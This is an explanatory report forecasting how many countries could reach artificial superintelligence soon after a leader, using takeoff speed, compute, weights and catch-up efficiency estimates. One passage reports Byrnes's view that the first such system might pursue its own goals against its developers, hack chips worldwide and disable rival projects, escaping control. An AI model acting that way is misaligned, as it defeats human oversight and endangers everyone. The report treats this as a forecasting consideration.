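# How many countries would reach artificial superintelligence soon after a key breakthrough, and which ones

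## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. No developer had announced one by December 2026. The question is how many other countries would reach ASI within one year of the first country to do so, and how many within five years.

The definition of superintelligence derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum (TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala) quotes his 1997 wording, which requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) sets a slightly stricter standard that covers every significant cognitive domain. Both definitions require more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report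 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as AI that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses the lower threshold of "most economically useful cognitive work" and notes that some experts avoid the term AGI altogether. Many forecasts are about AGI, so they are only indirect evidence about superintelligence.

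Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes takeoffs that last years and others that last days or hours. The key breakthrough is the advance after which a project can reach superintelligence without another discovery of the same size. The leader is the first country to reach a given capability, a follower is any country that reaches it later, and the lag is the time between them. The one-year and five-year windows both start when the leader reaches superintelligence, which may be well after the breakthrough. A follower that hears of the breakthrough early has two years to work before the windows start if takeoff lasts two years, but almost no time if it lasts a week.

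This report uses both a one-year and a five-year count because it is unclear how decisive a short lead would be. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay on AI and national security, argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. If that is right, a country that gets there in year four may be too late to matter. Otherwise, the five-year count is a better guide to the eventual balance of power than the one-year count.

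The lag between a leader and a follower is hard to measure, even for ordinary models. Developers release models in steps, so a follower's score rarely equals any score the leader ever had. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to handle this, which give different lags. One can match the follower to the leader's model with the next higher score, match it to the one with the next lower score, or fit smooth curves to both developers' scores. Secrecy also distorts the measurement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead because US laboratories often keep their best models in-house for a while, whereas Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. If a leader kept a superintelligence secret for six months, every follower's lag would look six months shorter than it was.

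### Compute, weights and distillation

Compute is computing power, counted in chips or in operations performed. Training compute is used to build a model. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and, more speculatively, 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). Inference compute is used to run the finished model, for instance each time someone asks it a question. Once a model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

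Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them and enough chips can run it. Training a model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot take them back afterwards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that organisations without specialised chips can still download smaller versions that run on conventional servers. These versions are seldom the best models.

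Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, without needing access to the stronger model's internals. It can be very cheap. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. Because distillation needs a stronger model that already exists, it cannot directly push the frontier forward. It helps followers, but a country that relied on it alone would not become the leader.

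### What counts as reaching it

Google DeepMind shows why it can be hard to decide which country "reaches" superintelligence. Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* describes a British start-up, founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014, that still has its headquarters in London and has research centres in several other countries. Its work could be counted as British or American.

The standard datasets differ in how they assign AI models to countries. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Yet its table lists DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 on Epoch's capability index against 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. By that listing, Britain shared the lead at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits Britain with one notable model in 2025, against 50 for the United States.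 Its stated rule assigns a model to every country where an author's institution is located, which allows double counting, while its tally by organisation puts DeepMind under Google. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the location of the primary organisation. An older article, South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, counts "London-based DeepMind" as part of the American lead. These differences come from counting rules, not mistakes, and the total at issue here is so small that the choice of rule can change it by half.

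Suppose, then, that the London laboratory makes the key breakthrough and its parent company trains a superintelligence with it. Has Britain reached superintelligence?

Britain would count as having reached superintelligence if it is enough that a firm on British soil built the system, but probably not if the British government has to control it. The government could regulate the laboratory or order its staff to stop work, but the laboratory's parent company is American and subject to American law. That balance could shift under pressure. In one scenario in *AI and Geopolitics*, by the American research organisation RAND, governments nationalise AI development.

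Holding the weights is separate from both. The weights sit on particular servers, and the company might keep copies in several countries or only in the United States. Even a copy in Britain would be of limited use without enough chips nearby to run thousands or millions of instances at once, since a handful would not give a country much of an economic or military advantage. Finally, Britons could rent access over the internet, as could customers nearly everywhere else, until the owner or its government cut them off.

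The count depends heavily on what qualifies as reaching superintelligence. If renting access is enough, dozens of countries reach it on the day the product goes on sale. If holding the weights is enough, the number might stay at one for years, rise to two after a theft, or jump to almost every country after a public release. Requiring countries to have chips as well lowers the count again.

A fairly strict definition is most useful for questions of power. A country reaches superintelligence when an organisation under its government's authority can run such a system at scale without any foreign party's permission. From here on, "reaches" without a qualifier has this meaning. In the London case, the United States is therefore the leader, and Britain becomes a follower only when it has the weights, the chips and the legal power to use both. Joint projects are harder to classify. If several European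 states built a system together, it could count as one arrival or as many, depending on which of them could keep it running if the others withdrew.

### Where AI stood in December 2026, and what would be a surprise

American companies had the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and China was second, some months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* treats the United States and China as the leading hubs. Outside those two countries, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) highlights models from Japan, France, Canada, South Korea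 and the United Arab Emirates.

An unexpected country is one absent from most forecasters' lists of the first two or three to reach superintelligence. The United States and China would be on almost any such list, so disagreement starts at third place. South Korea is a candidate because it produced five notable models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, more than any country except those two. Britain is another because DeepMind is based there, but Axios leaves it out, presumably because Google's models count as American.

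Outsiders can be surprised by a firm even when they expected its country to be a contender. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that most people had never heard of the company. Anyone who had listed China would still have had the right country. The same is true of RAND's "Chinese Surprise" scenario, in which three Chinese organisations announce a major AI breakthrough and the surprise is the timing. Misjudging firms and dates is therefore only weak evidence that outsiders will miss a country.

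### Three kinds of breakthrough

How many countries can follow depends heavily on what they would have to copy. CeSIA lists three ways one organisation could gain a decisive lead: a single breakthrough, an exceptional advantage in scale, and AI that improves itself. With some adjustment, these can serve as three kinds of key breakthrough.

A low-compute idea is a new method so efficient that it needs only a modest stock of chips. It is debatable whether such an idea exists. If one does, followers mainly lack knowledge of the method, which might spread through a paper, a conversation or an engineer who changes jobs. This case has the most possible followers and gives an unexpected country its best chance of reaching superintelligence.

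A scale result comes from training a much larger model by methods that are already widely known. Secrecy therefore gives little advantage, but the training is enormously expensive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010 and could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other constraints. At the historical rate, that is about six more years of growth. If superintelligence appeared near the end of that period, only a few countries would be able to build it at first, even if the others understood the method well.

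The automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems do the work of AI researchers well enough to drive progress themselves. Bostrom called the starting point a "seed AI", a system that designs a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Inference compute matters more here than in the other cases because it determines how many artificial researchers can work at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the supply of chips for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running models improves about tenfold, so the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could rise 25-fold a year. A leader with far more chips than its followers could so extend its lead while they were still reproducing its first step. But a follower that stole or distilled the automated researcher would also gain a research staff, and it is not obvious which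 effect would be larger.

These can overlap. Automated researchers might well discover an idea that takes little compute to use, and a breakthrough that began with scale would then spread as knowledge does.

### The parts of the forecast

The forecast for any one follower depends on whether it has five things. The first is knowledge of what the leader did, or enough hints to rediscover it. The second is enough compute to run the system and, unless the follower obtains the weights, to build it. The third is people who can turn the knowledge into a working system. The fourth is a government or firms willing to fund the attempt and accept the risks. The fifth is freedom from interference, since a rival may cut off the follower's chips, sabotage its data centres or threaten more serious action.

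Write *p* for the probability that a given country has all five in time to reach superintelligence by a given date. Then, with the bar meaning "given that",

*p* = P(knowledge) × P(compute | knowledge) × P(people | knowledge, compute) × P(will | the previous three) × P(no interference | the other four).

If every factor has an invented value of 0.8, *p* is about 0.33, so a country that looks well placed on each count is still more likely to miss the date than to meet it. The word "given" matters because a government with a strong will buys chips and recruits engineers, so a country with the first few parts in place probably has the others too. Multiplying five separate guesses as if they were independent will therefore usually produce an estimate that is too low.

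Adding up *p* over all the candidates gives the expected number of followers, but the same expected number can come with very different odds that none or many follow. If ten countries each have a one-in-ten chance, the expected number is one. If their chances are independent, the probability that none follows is about 35 per cent. If all ten depend on the same leak of weights, there is a 90 per cent chance that none follows and a 10 per cent chance that all ten do, so a middle figure such as one may not be a sensible answer to "how many?"

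Europe and China show how far one part can make up for another. Negele and colleagues find that Europe hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, yet they place its companies only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. China also stays close, though 80,000 Hours puts its computing power at roughly a sixteenth of America's. Part of the explanation is that followers get help from the leader, mostly against its will. According to ChinaTalk, they distil the leader's models, adopt methods it has already proved and buy training data for less a few months later. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China's lag would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months. If the leader kept a breakthrough secret and never offered it for sale, followers would lose much of this help, so their lag would probably be longer than it is today.

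Interference is the part most open to deliberate change. According to Tom's Hardware, tighter American rules on renting out chips in Asia have reportedly delayed releases by the Chinese developer Zhipu. It is also hard to say where such measures would stop. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies suggested that a larger lead was always better.

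## Arguments from the kind of breakthrough

How many countries reach superintelligence close together depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far behind the leader its rivals are when it begins. In the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that if takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects could well go through it together. For lengths in between, either could happen. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary for an online reading group, lists other factors that change the gap between projects, such as how easily ideas spread and whether governments confiscate the winner's gains.

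### Takeoff against lag

These examples assume a seven-month lag, about what ChinaTalk's figures imply for China today, and a follower that goes through takeoff at the same speed as the leader. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader has superintelligence for more than six months before the follower begins takeoff. If it lasts six months, the leader finishes one month before the follower begins. If it lasts three years, the follower is 29 months in, or about four-fifths of the way through, when the leader finishes.

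In all three cases, the follower reaches superintelligence seven months after the leader unless someone stops it. The one-year count is therefore the same whether takeoff lasts a week or three years. But a faster takeoff leaves the follower weaker relative to the leader during those seven months. After a one-week takeoff, a country with roughly human-level AI faces one with superintelligence and has little chance of resisting interference. The follower's systems may be nearly as good as the leader's if takeoff lasts three years.

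This assumes that progress is steady, but takeoff may well speed up towards the end. Bostrom gave the example of a one-year takeoff in which the leader is six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do, and then only three more to become strongly superintelligent. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches that point, even though their takeoffs overlap for six months. Similarly, in the three-year case, if most of the gains come in the last six months, a follower seven months behind has none of them when the leader finishes.

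A follower may move faster than the leader, because copying is often quicker than inventing. But Bostrom warned that a project too far behind may be unable to use the leader's advances at all. He also thought that switching to a rival's better approach could take many months, even for a project that watched the rival closely. One reader in Grace's group objected that a government with access to the rival's code could just run it. That seems right if the breakthrough needs few chips, but the code alone is not much help if the breakthrough needs an enormous cluster.

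Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in a guest section of Grace's post that a small group would get far enough ahead for any of this to matter. New technologies usually spread, because a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. The group also usually gains more by selling or leasing the method than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Even in wartime, he expected coalitions to share technology until at most a handful of factions were left. Sharing would not necessarily mean that many countries reached superintelligence, since an ally that can use a system only with the leader's permission has not reached it.

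### Byrnes's case for many arrivals

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects a jump of roughly that size. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding agents, will never become superintelligent, however much developers enlarge and refine them. He expects superintelligence to come instead from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm similar to the brain's that nobody has yet found.

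He guesses that one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, could run a human-level system at human speed and could even train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth would be about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, and to finish a training run in perhaps a couple of weeks.

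He also estimates that once the new approach does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says the same step involves millions of person-years of research in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence.

If all this is right, compute hardly limits the number of followers. Byrnes thinks that once the method is public and mature, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He does not say which countries they would be in, but a single university department can afford ten H100s, so nearly any country with a competent machine-learning group could follow, including many that nobody lists as contenders.

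Yet the same premises suggest that only one project might reach superintelligence. If so little work separates an unimpressive system from a superintelligent one, the first group to succeed may do so very suddenly. Byrnes expects the whole transition to take two years at most, and a single training run might complete it within a week. He thinks it would be hard to stop the first such system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It could hack into chips around the world or disable competing projects before anyone had copied it. Most of the tens of thousands of actors able to train a superintelligence might therefore never get the chance.

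The number of countries depends largely on when the key idea becomes public. Byrnes thinks the relevant research is mostly done by people who experiment with toy models and post papers and code online. If the decisive paper appears a year before anyone completes the system, groups in many countries could be working on the final steps at once, and some might finish within days of each other. If one group does the final steps in private, everyone else starts from much further back. Even a short lag can be longer than such a takeoff. If the follower starts eight weeks after the leader and takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has superintelligence for six weeks before the follower begins.

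The number of countries could also be zero. Byrnes expects the first system of this kind to pursue its own goals against its developers' wishes, unless someone first makes a technical breakthrough in controlling it. No government would control a system that had escaped its developers, so no country would count as having reached superintelligence.

### What the human brain proves

Byrnes bases his confidence mainly on the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats one basic unit about 100 million times. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is fairly small, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

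The brain proves that a general learner can work without an LLM's vast store of text, but it is less clear what the brain implies about cost. One commenter on the essay put the compute of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 15 times Byrnes's training figure, and priced it at $200,000 in 2025 and perhaps $30,000 five years later. Almost any government could afford either. Another commenter argued that brains are better than chips at moving information between many connections, and suggested that matching one would take 5,000 GPUs. That number came from a chatbot and the commenter had not checked it, but many countries could obtain even 5,000 GPUs. So the number of countries that could follow does not depend much on the exact estimate of the brain's computing power.

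Finding the algorithm might take far more compute than running it. Evolution selected among designs for hundreds of millions of years, and human researchers might also need a great deal of compute for their search. In that case a country with large computing clusters would probably lead, and copies that need little compute to run would come later.

The brain is also only weak evidence that the breakthrough would come all at once. As one commenter pointed out, evolution works by small changes, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it first appeared. The genome has room for, say, 20 separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them might be useful but far from superintelligent. Another commenter replied that a copied machine can fail to work until the last part is in place, even if its inventors improved the original step by step. Byrnes answered that his claim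 covers only the period after the new AI starts doing impressive things that LLMs cannot. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but nothing about the brain shows that this period would take 30 person-years rather than 3,000. Getting from farming to rockets also took billions of brains learning from each other over thousands of years.

### Why nobody has found it, and whether takeoff would be slower

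One objection is that if such a valuable idea existed, someone would have found it already. AI companies spend billions of dollars on research and would profit enormously from a method that needed a thousandth of the compute. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but he offers some exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also notes that causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

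The economist Robin Hanson had a different reason for doubt. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalls that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. If the same is true of superintelligence, there may be no single secret for a small country to learn. However, Hanson left the field in the 1990s, and at least one design, the Transformer, has made a huge difference since. It replaced an older type of network in 2017 and 2018 and is the basis of today's LLMs.

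Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued for a slower takeoff in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects the first versions of the new method to be weak and inefficient, and developers to combine them with LLMs and run them on existing large clusters. Someone with a much bigger cluster would then automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also argues that a simple core would not guarantee fast progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but making them as good as they are took years of work.

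The two also disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes says reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work and going far beyond it took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that this second step needed 30 to 300 times as much compute. He measures the step as about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, and expects AI that matches top human experts to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same step would take nearly 40,000 times as much. If a system at the level of a skilled human needed one gaming GPU, a superintelligent one would need tens of thousands unless the algorithms also improved, so building it would again depend on large-scale compute.

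Byrnes replies that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that holds back superintelligence but not the impressive results that come before it, and he cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests efficiency, since an early version might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime and reducing that would take time. Greenblatt's account seems more plausible, because developers rarely wait for an efficient version of a method if one that uses more compute already works. It would make a country with large clusters the likely leader, with smaller countries following as the method came to need less compute.

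Byrnes has not changed his mind. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that, apart from the Transformer, better core learning algorithms have improved training efficiency perhaps tenfold since 2018. He infers that researchers quickly get close to the limit of whatever approach they are using, which would fit a sudden takeoff once they find the right one. But he calls this fairly weak evidence and says he is far from an expert on LLMs. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* arguing that any long series of efficiency gains in LLMs comes from their reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. Early in 2026 he admitted that LLMs had become more capable than he would have guessed, which is a problem for the many-country scenario because it requires LLMs to stall before they reach superintelligence.

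### The case for scale

On the opposite view, capability comes mainly from scale, so only countries with very large clusters can reach superintelligence. Good ideas still matter, but they bring larger gains to whoever has more compute. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports this with experiments. Most of the innovations the researchers tested gave small gains that were the same at every scale and totaled less than a tenfold improvement. Most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that help more as training compute grows.

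Byrnes illustrates the effect with invented numbers, supposing that the Transformer is *N* times as efficient as its predecessor at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. A follower that learned the method but had only a 2018-sized cluster would get a tenth of the efficiency gain and would also have less compute. Under these conditions, a small country that obtained a leaked idea would still not match a large one.

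Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail without limits on compute too. If so, a leader that kept its methods secret but did not restrict its rivals' chips might gain only a short lead over a rival with a similar cluster.

A country could build a big enough cluster and still lag because it lacked training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better training data, though he bases this on experience and offers no detailed evidence. AI companies pay human experts to write some of this data and use large models to generate more.

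None of this rules out a route to superintelligence that takes little compute, because the evidence is about LLMs and a different kind of algorithm could get much more from each operation. One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that several newer designs perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better, and concluded that most gains must come from scale. Another explanation could equally be that these designs share a limit that some other approach would avoid. New methods also matter within the LLM approach. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

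Still, the scale view has the better record so far, because LLMs have kept improving as developers spent more on them, and no brain-like system has rivaled them. If that view is right, the number of countries that could soon follow the leader depends on the size of the decisive training run. If the run is only slightly larger than earlier ones, a rival can catch up by adding chips. If it takes most of the electricity and chips available to the leader, perhaps one other country could match it within a year.

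### If AI systems find the new idea

An idea that would make superintelligence cheap to build might exist but be too hard for people to find without help from AI. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will discover it by themselves, and says he would not much care if they did, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But the number of countries that reach superintelligence soon after the discovery depends heavily on who owns the AI that makes it.

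If the best AI researchers are systems that a company keeps for its own use, the company with the most chips can run the most of them and will probably find the idea first. Fewer humans need to know the idea, so a rival has fewer people to hire or bribe. Bostrom made a similar point about AI projects in general, noting that software doesn't have disgruntled employees. The leader's head start might then grow, depending on how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. Forethought thinks methods that depend on scale could make an explosive speed-up either more or less likely.

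But if companies sell access to equally good AI researchers, a small team abroad could ask the same system to work on the same problem. Several countries might then find the idea within months. Hints that a cheap method exists would also help, because other teams and their AI systems would know the search was worth funding. This is probably the most likely way for an unexpected country to reach superintelligence early, since it would need only a subscription and a few people who knew what to look for, without a large cluster of its own for the final step.

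The table gives rough judgements, based on these arguments, of how many countries other than the leader could reach superintelligence within five years if nobody stopped them.

| Kind of breakthrough | Possible followers | Expected lag of the first follower | Who might surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-compute idea, published early | 50 or more | Days to a year | Almost any country with a strong university group or start-up |
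| Low-compute idea, kept secret | 5 to 50, depending on leaks and rediscovery | One to three years | A country whose researchers already work on alternatives to LLMs |
| Scale result | 1 to 5 | Months for a rival with a similar cluster, otherwise years | A country that hosts or quickly buys very large clusters |
| Automated AI research | 1 to 6 | Six months to two years, or longer if the lead grows | A country that obtains the weights and already has the chips |
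| Low-compute idea found by AI | 5 to 50, fewer if the best AI stays in-house | Months if others can rent similar AI, otherwise one to three years | A small country whose researchers rent a leading AI system |

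## How fast the compute needed to repeat an advance falls

A country with far less compute than the leader may still be able to repeat an advance by waiting, because the compute needed to reach a fixed capability keeps falling. Catch-up efficiency (*g*) is the factor by which it falls each year. If *g* is 10, a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations now will take 10²⁵ in a year. This fall matters most for a breakthrough that comes from scale, since one that comes from a low-compute idea already takes few chips to repeat.

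### How a capability spreads while the leader stays ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how spending on compute translates into performance. Hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can buy with *i* dollars, *b* = H(*i*). The developer's algorithms determine how well a model trained with those operations performs, *p* = A(*b*), so *p* = A(H(*i*)). Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, so the same money buys more performance each year. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

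The fall in the compute needed to repeat an advance has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so poorer developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer who spends as much as before gets a better model, so the richest can reach new levels of performance.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary "Capability X" and three developers. At first, none of them can reach it. The largest investor can reach it after one round of efficiency gains, a company with a moderate budget after a second, and an individual after a third. By then, the same gains have taken the largest investor well past Capability X.

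The number of countries that reach superintelligence depends on the access effect, because a follower gets there once it passes the threshold, however far ahead the leader is. The performance effect matters because it may give the leader the means to stop the others. The performance effect is weaker if performance has a ceiling. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so better algorithms for that task mostly help whoever is behind.

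The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from better algorithms, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. Pilz and colleagues then relax each assumption. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 in 2023, an increase that few others could match. OpenAI also described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's. Higher spending and greater secrecy both widen the leader's advantage, but a follower that downloads or steals a finished model does not have to train one.

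### The lag formula

A simple version of the model gives the length of the wait. Suppose the leader trains a model with *C* operations and a follower can afford only a fraction *f* of that. After *t* years, the same capability takes *C*/*g*ᵗ operations. The follower can train its own version once that equals *fC*, which happens at

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*).

With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower waits about 25 months if *g* is 3, nine months if it is 20 and seven months if it is 60. The delay grows with the logarithm of the shortage, so a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute waits twice as long, and each further tenfold shortage adds the same delay again. If *g* is high, even a follower with very little compute can repeat the advance fairly soon.

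Followers also buy more chips while they wait. If a follower's compute grows by a factor *h* each year, the formula becomes *t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*gh*). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that hardware for the same money improves about 1.3-fold a year. Even with a flat budget, a country that spends all of it on new chips would therefore wait about 20 months instead of 25. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown far faster, so the table gives the wait in months both with and without a yearly tripling of the follower's compute.

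| *g* | 1/10 of leader's compute, no growth | 1/100, no growth | 1/10, tripling yearly | 1/100, tripling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 13 | 25 |
| 10 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 20 | 9 | 18 | 7 | 13 |
| 60 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 11 |

The formula leaves out the leader's later growth because that growth gives the leader new capabilities but does not delay a follower in reaching the earlier one.

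The formula also gives the minimum compute a country needs to be included in the one-year or five-year count. A country whose compute does not grow needs at least 1/*g* of the leader's compute to follow within one year, and at least 1/*g*⁵ to follow within five. These fractions are 1/3 and 1/243 if *g* = 3, and 1/10 and 1/100,000 if *g* = 10.

Suppose the first superintelligence takes 10²⁹ operations to train. Five years later, with *g* = 3, repeating it would take about 4 × 10²⁶, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and only a few countries could manage that today. With *g* = 10, it would take 10²⁴, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. At GPT-4's reported cost, that would be about $5 million, which almost any government could pay. The one-year count depends much less on *g*, because few countries have even a tenth of the leader's compute.

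These waits cover only training compute. They apply to a follower that knows the method from the first day, and they exclude the training run itself, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts at perhaps three months. The follower also needs enough chips to run the finished system at scale.

### Estimates of catch-up efficiency

By the standard historical estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months. Anson Ho and colleagues reached this estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their data end just as today's AI industry was taking off. The data also cover only pre-training, in which a model first learns from a large body of general text, and leave out the later stages that teach it to follow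 instructions and reason.

Ho has since criticised the paper in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI that gives the estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho also concedes that the paper wrongly treated all laboratories as having equally good software at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that because of this error, the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

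Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found much faster progress among newer models. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of about 80 models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which at the time averaged ten tests. For each of a dozen score thresholds, Scher picked out the models that passed it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median line implies *g* = 16, and an average weighted towards the thresholds Scher trusted most implies about 60. Allowing for other evidence, Scher expected *g* to be 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

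Scher also compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The second came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That alone implies *g* of about 40.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a less direct route. They combined results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

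score = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share a training recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But this estimate relies on just 12 Llama models. Using one generation alone gives a factor of 4, using another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. As a cross-check, they fitted lines much as Scher did and got a median factor of 10, with results from 2 to 400.

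Later estimates still differ widely. Ho's February 2026 essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets only about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. However, Tadepalli focuses mainly on how efficiently finished models run, so training efficiency is a secondary part of that figure.

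For a follower that can read the leader's papers and query its models, the best guess seems to be between 10 and 20. Scher's method measures almost exactly what such a follower needs to know, and the lower estimates mostly leave out later-stage training or distillation. This range does not show how much researchers disagree about where the gains come from.

### Objections to the high estimates

Some of the apparent gain may come from the tests, because developers tune models to do well on popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Either can raise a new model's score without making it more capable in general. The Artificial Analysis index also includes tasks, such as using software tools, that hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023, which makes older models look worse. Ho thinks tuning is a reason to be only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because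 newer models also improve on other tasks.

Line-fitting is also unreliable when each line passes through only two to eight models. Scher's thresholds give values of *g* from about 2 to 30,000. Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year. More likely, Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed to.

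A commenter on Scher's post suggested separate estimates for catching up with wasteful models and with efficient ones. When Scher removed the two models that the commenter thought most wasteful, the weighted average fell from about 60 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The two made similar forecasts of how far the compute needed for one particular score would fall over the next year. The commenter's central guess was about 13-fold and Scher's was 20-fold.

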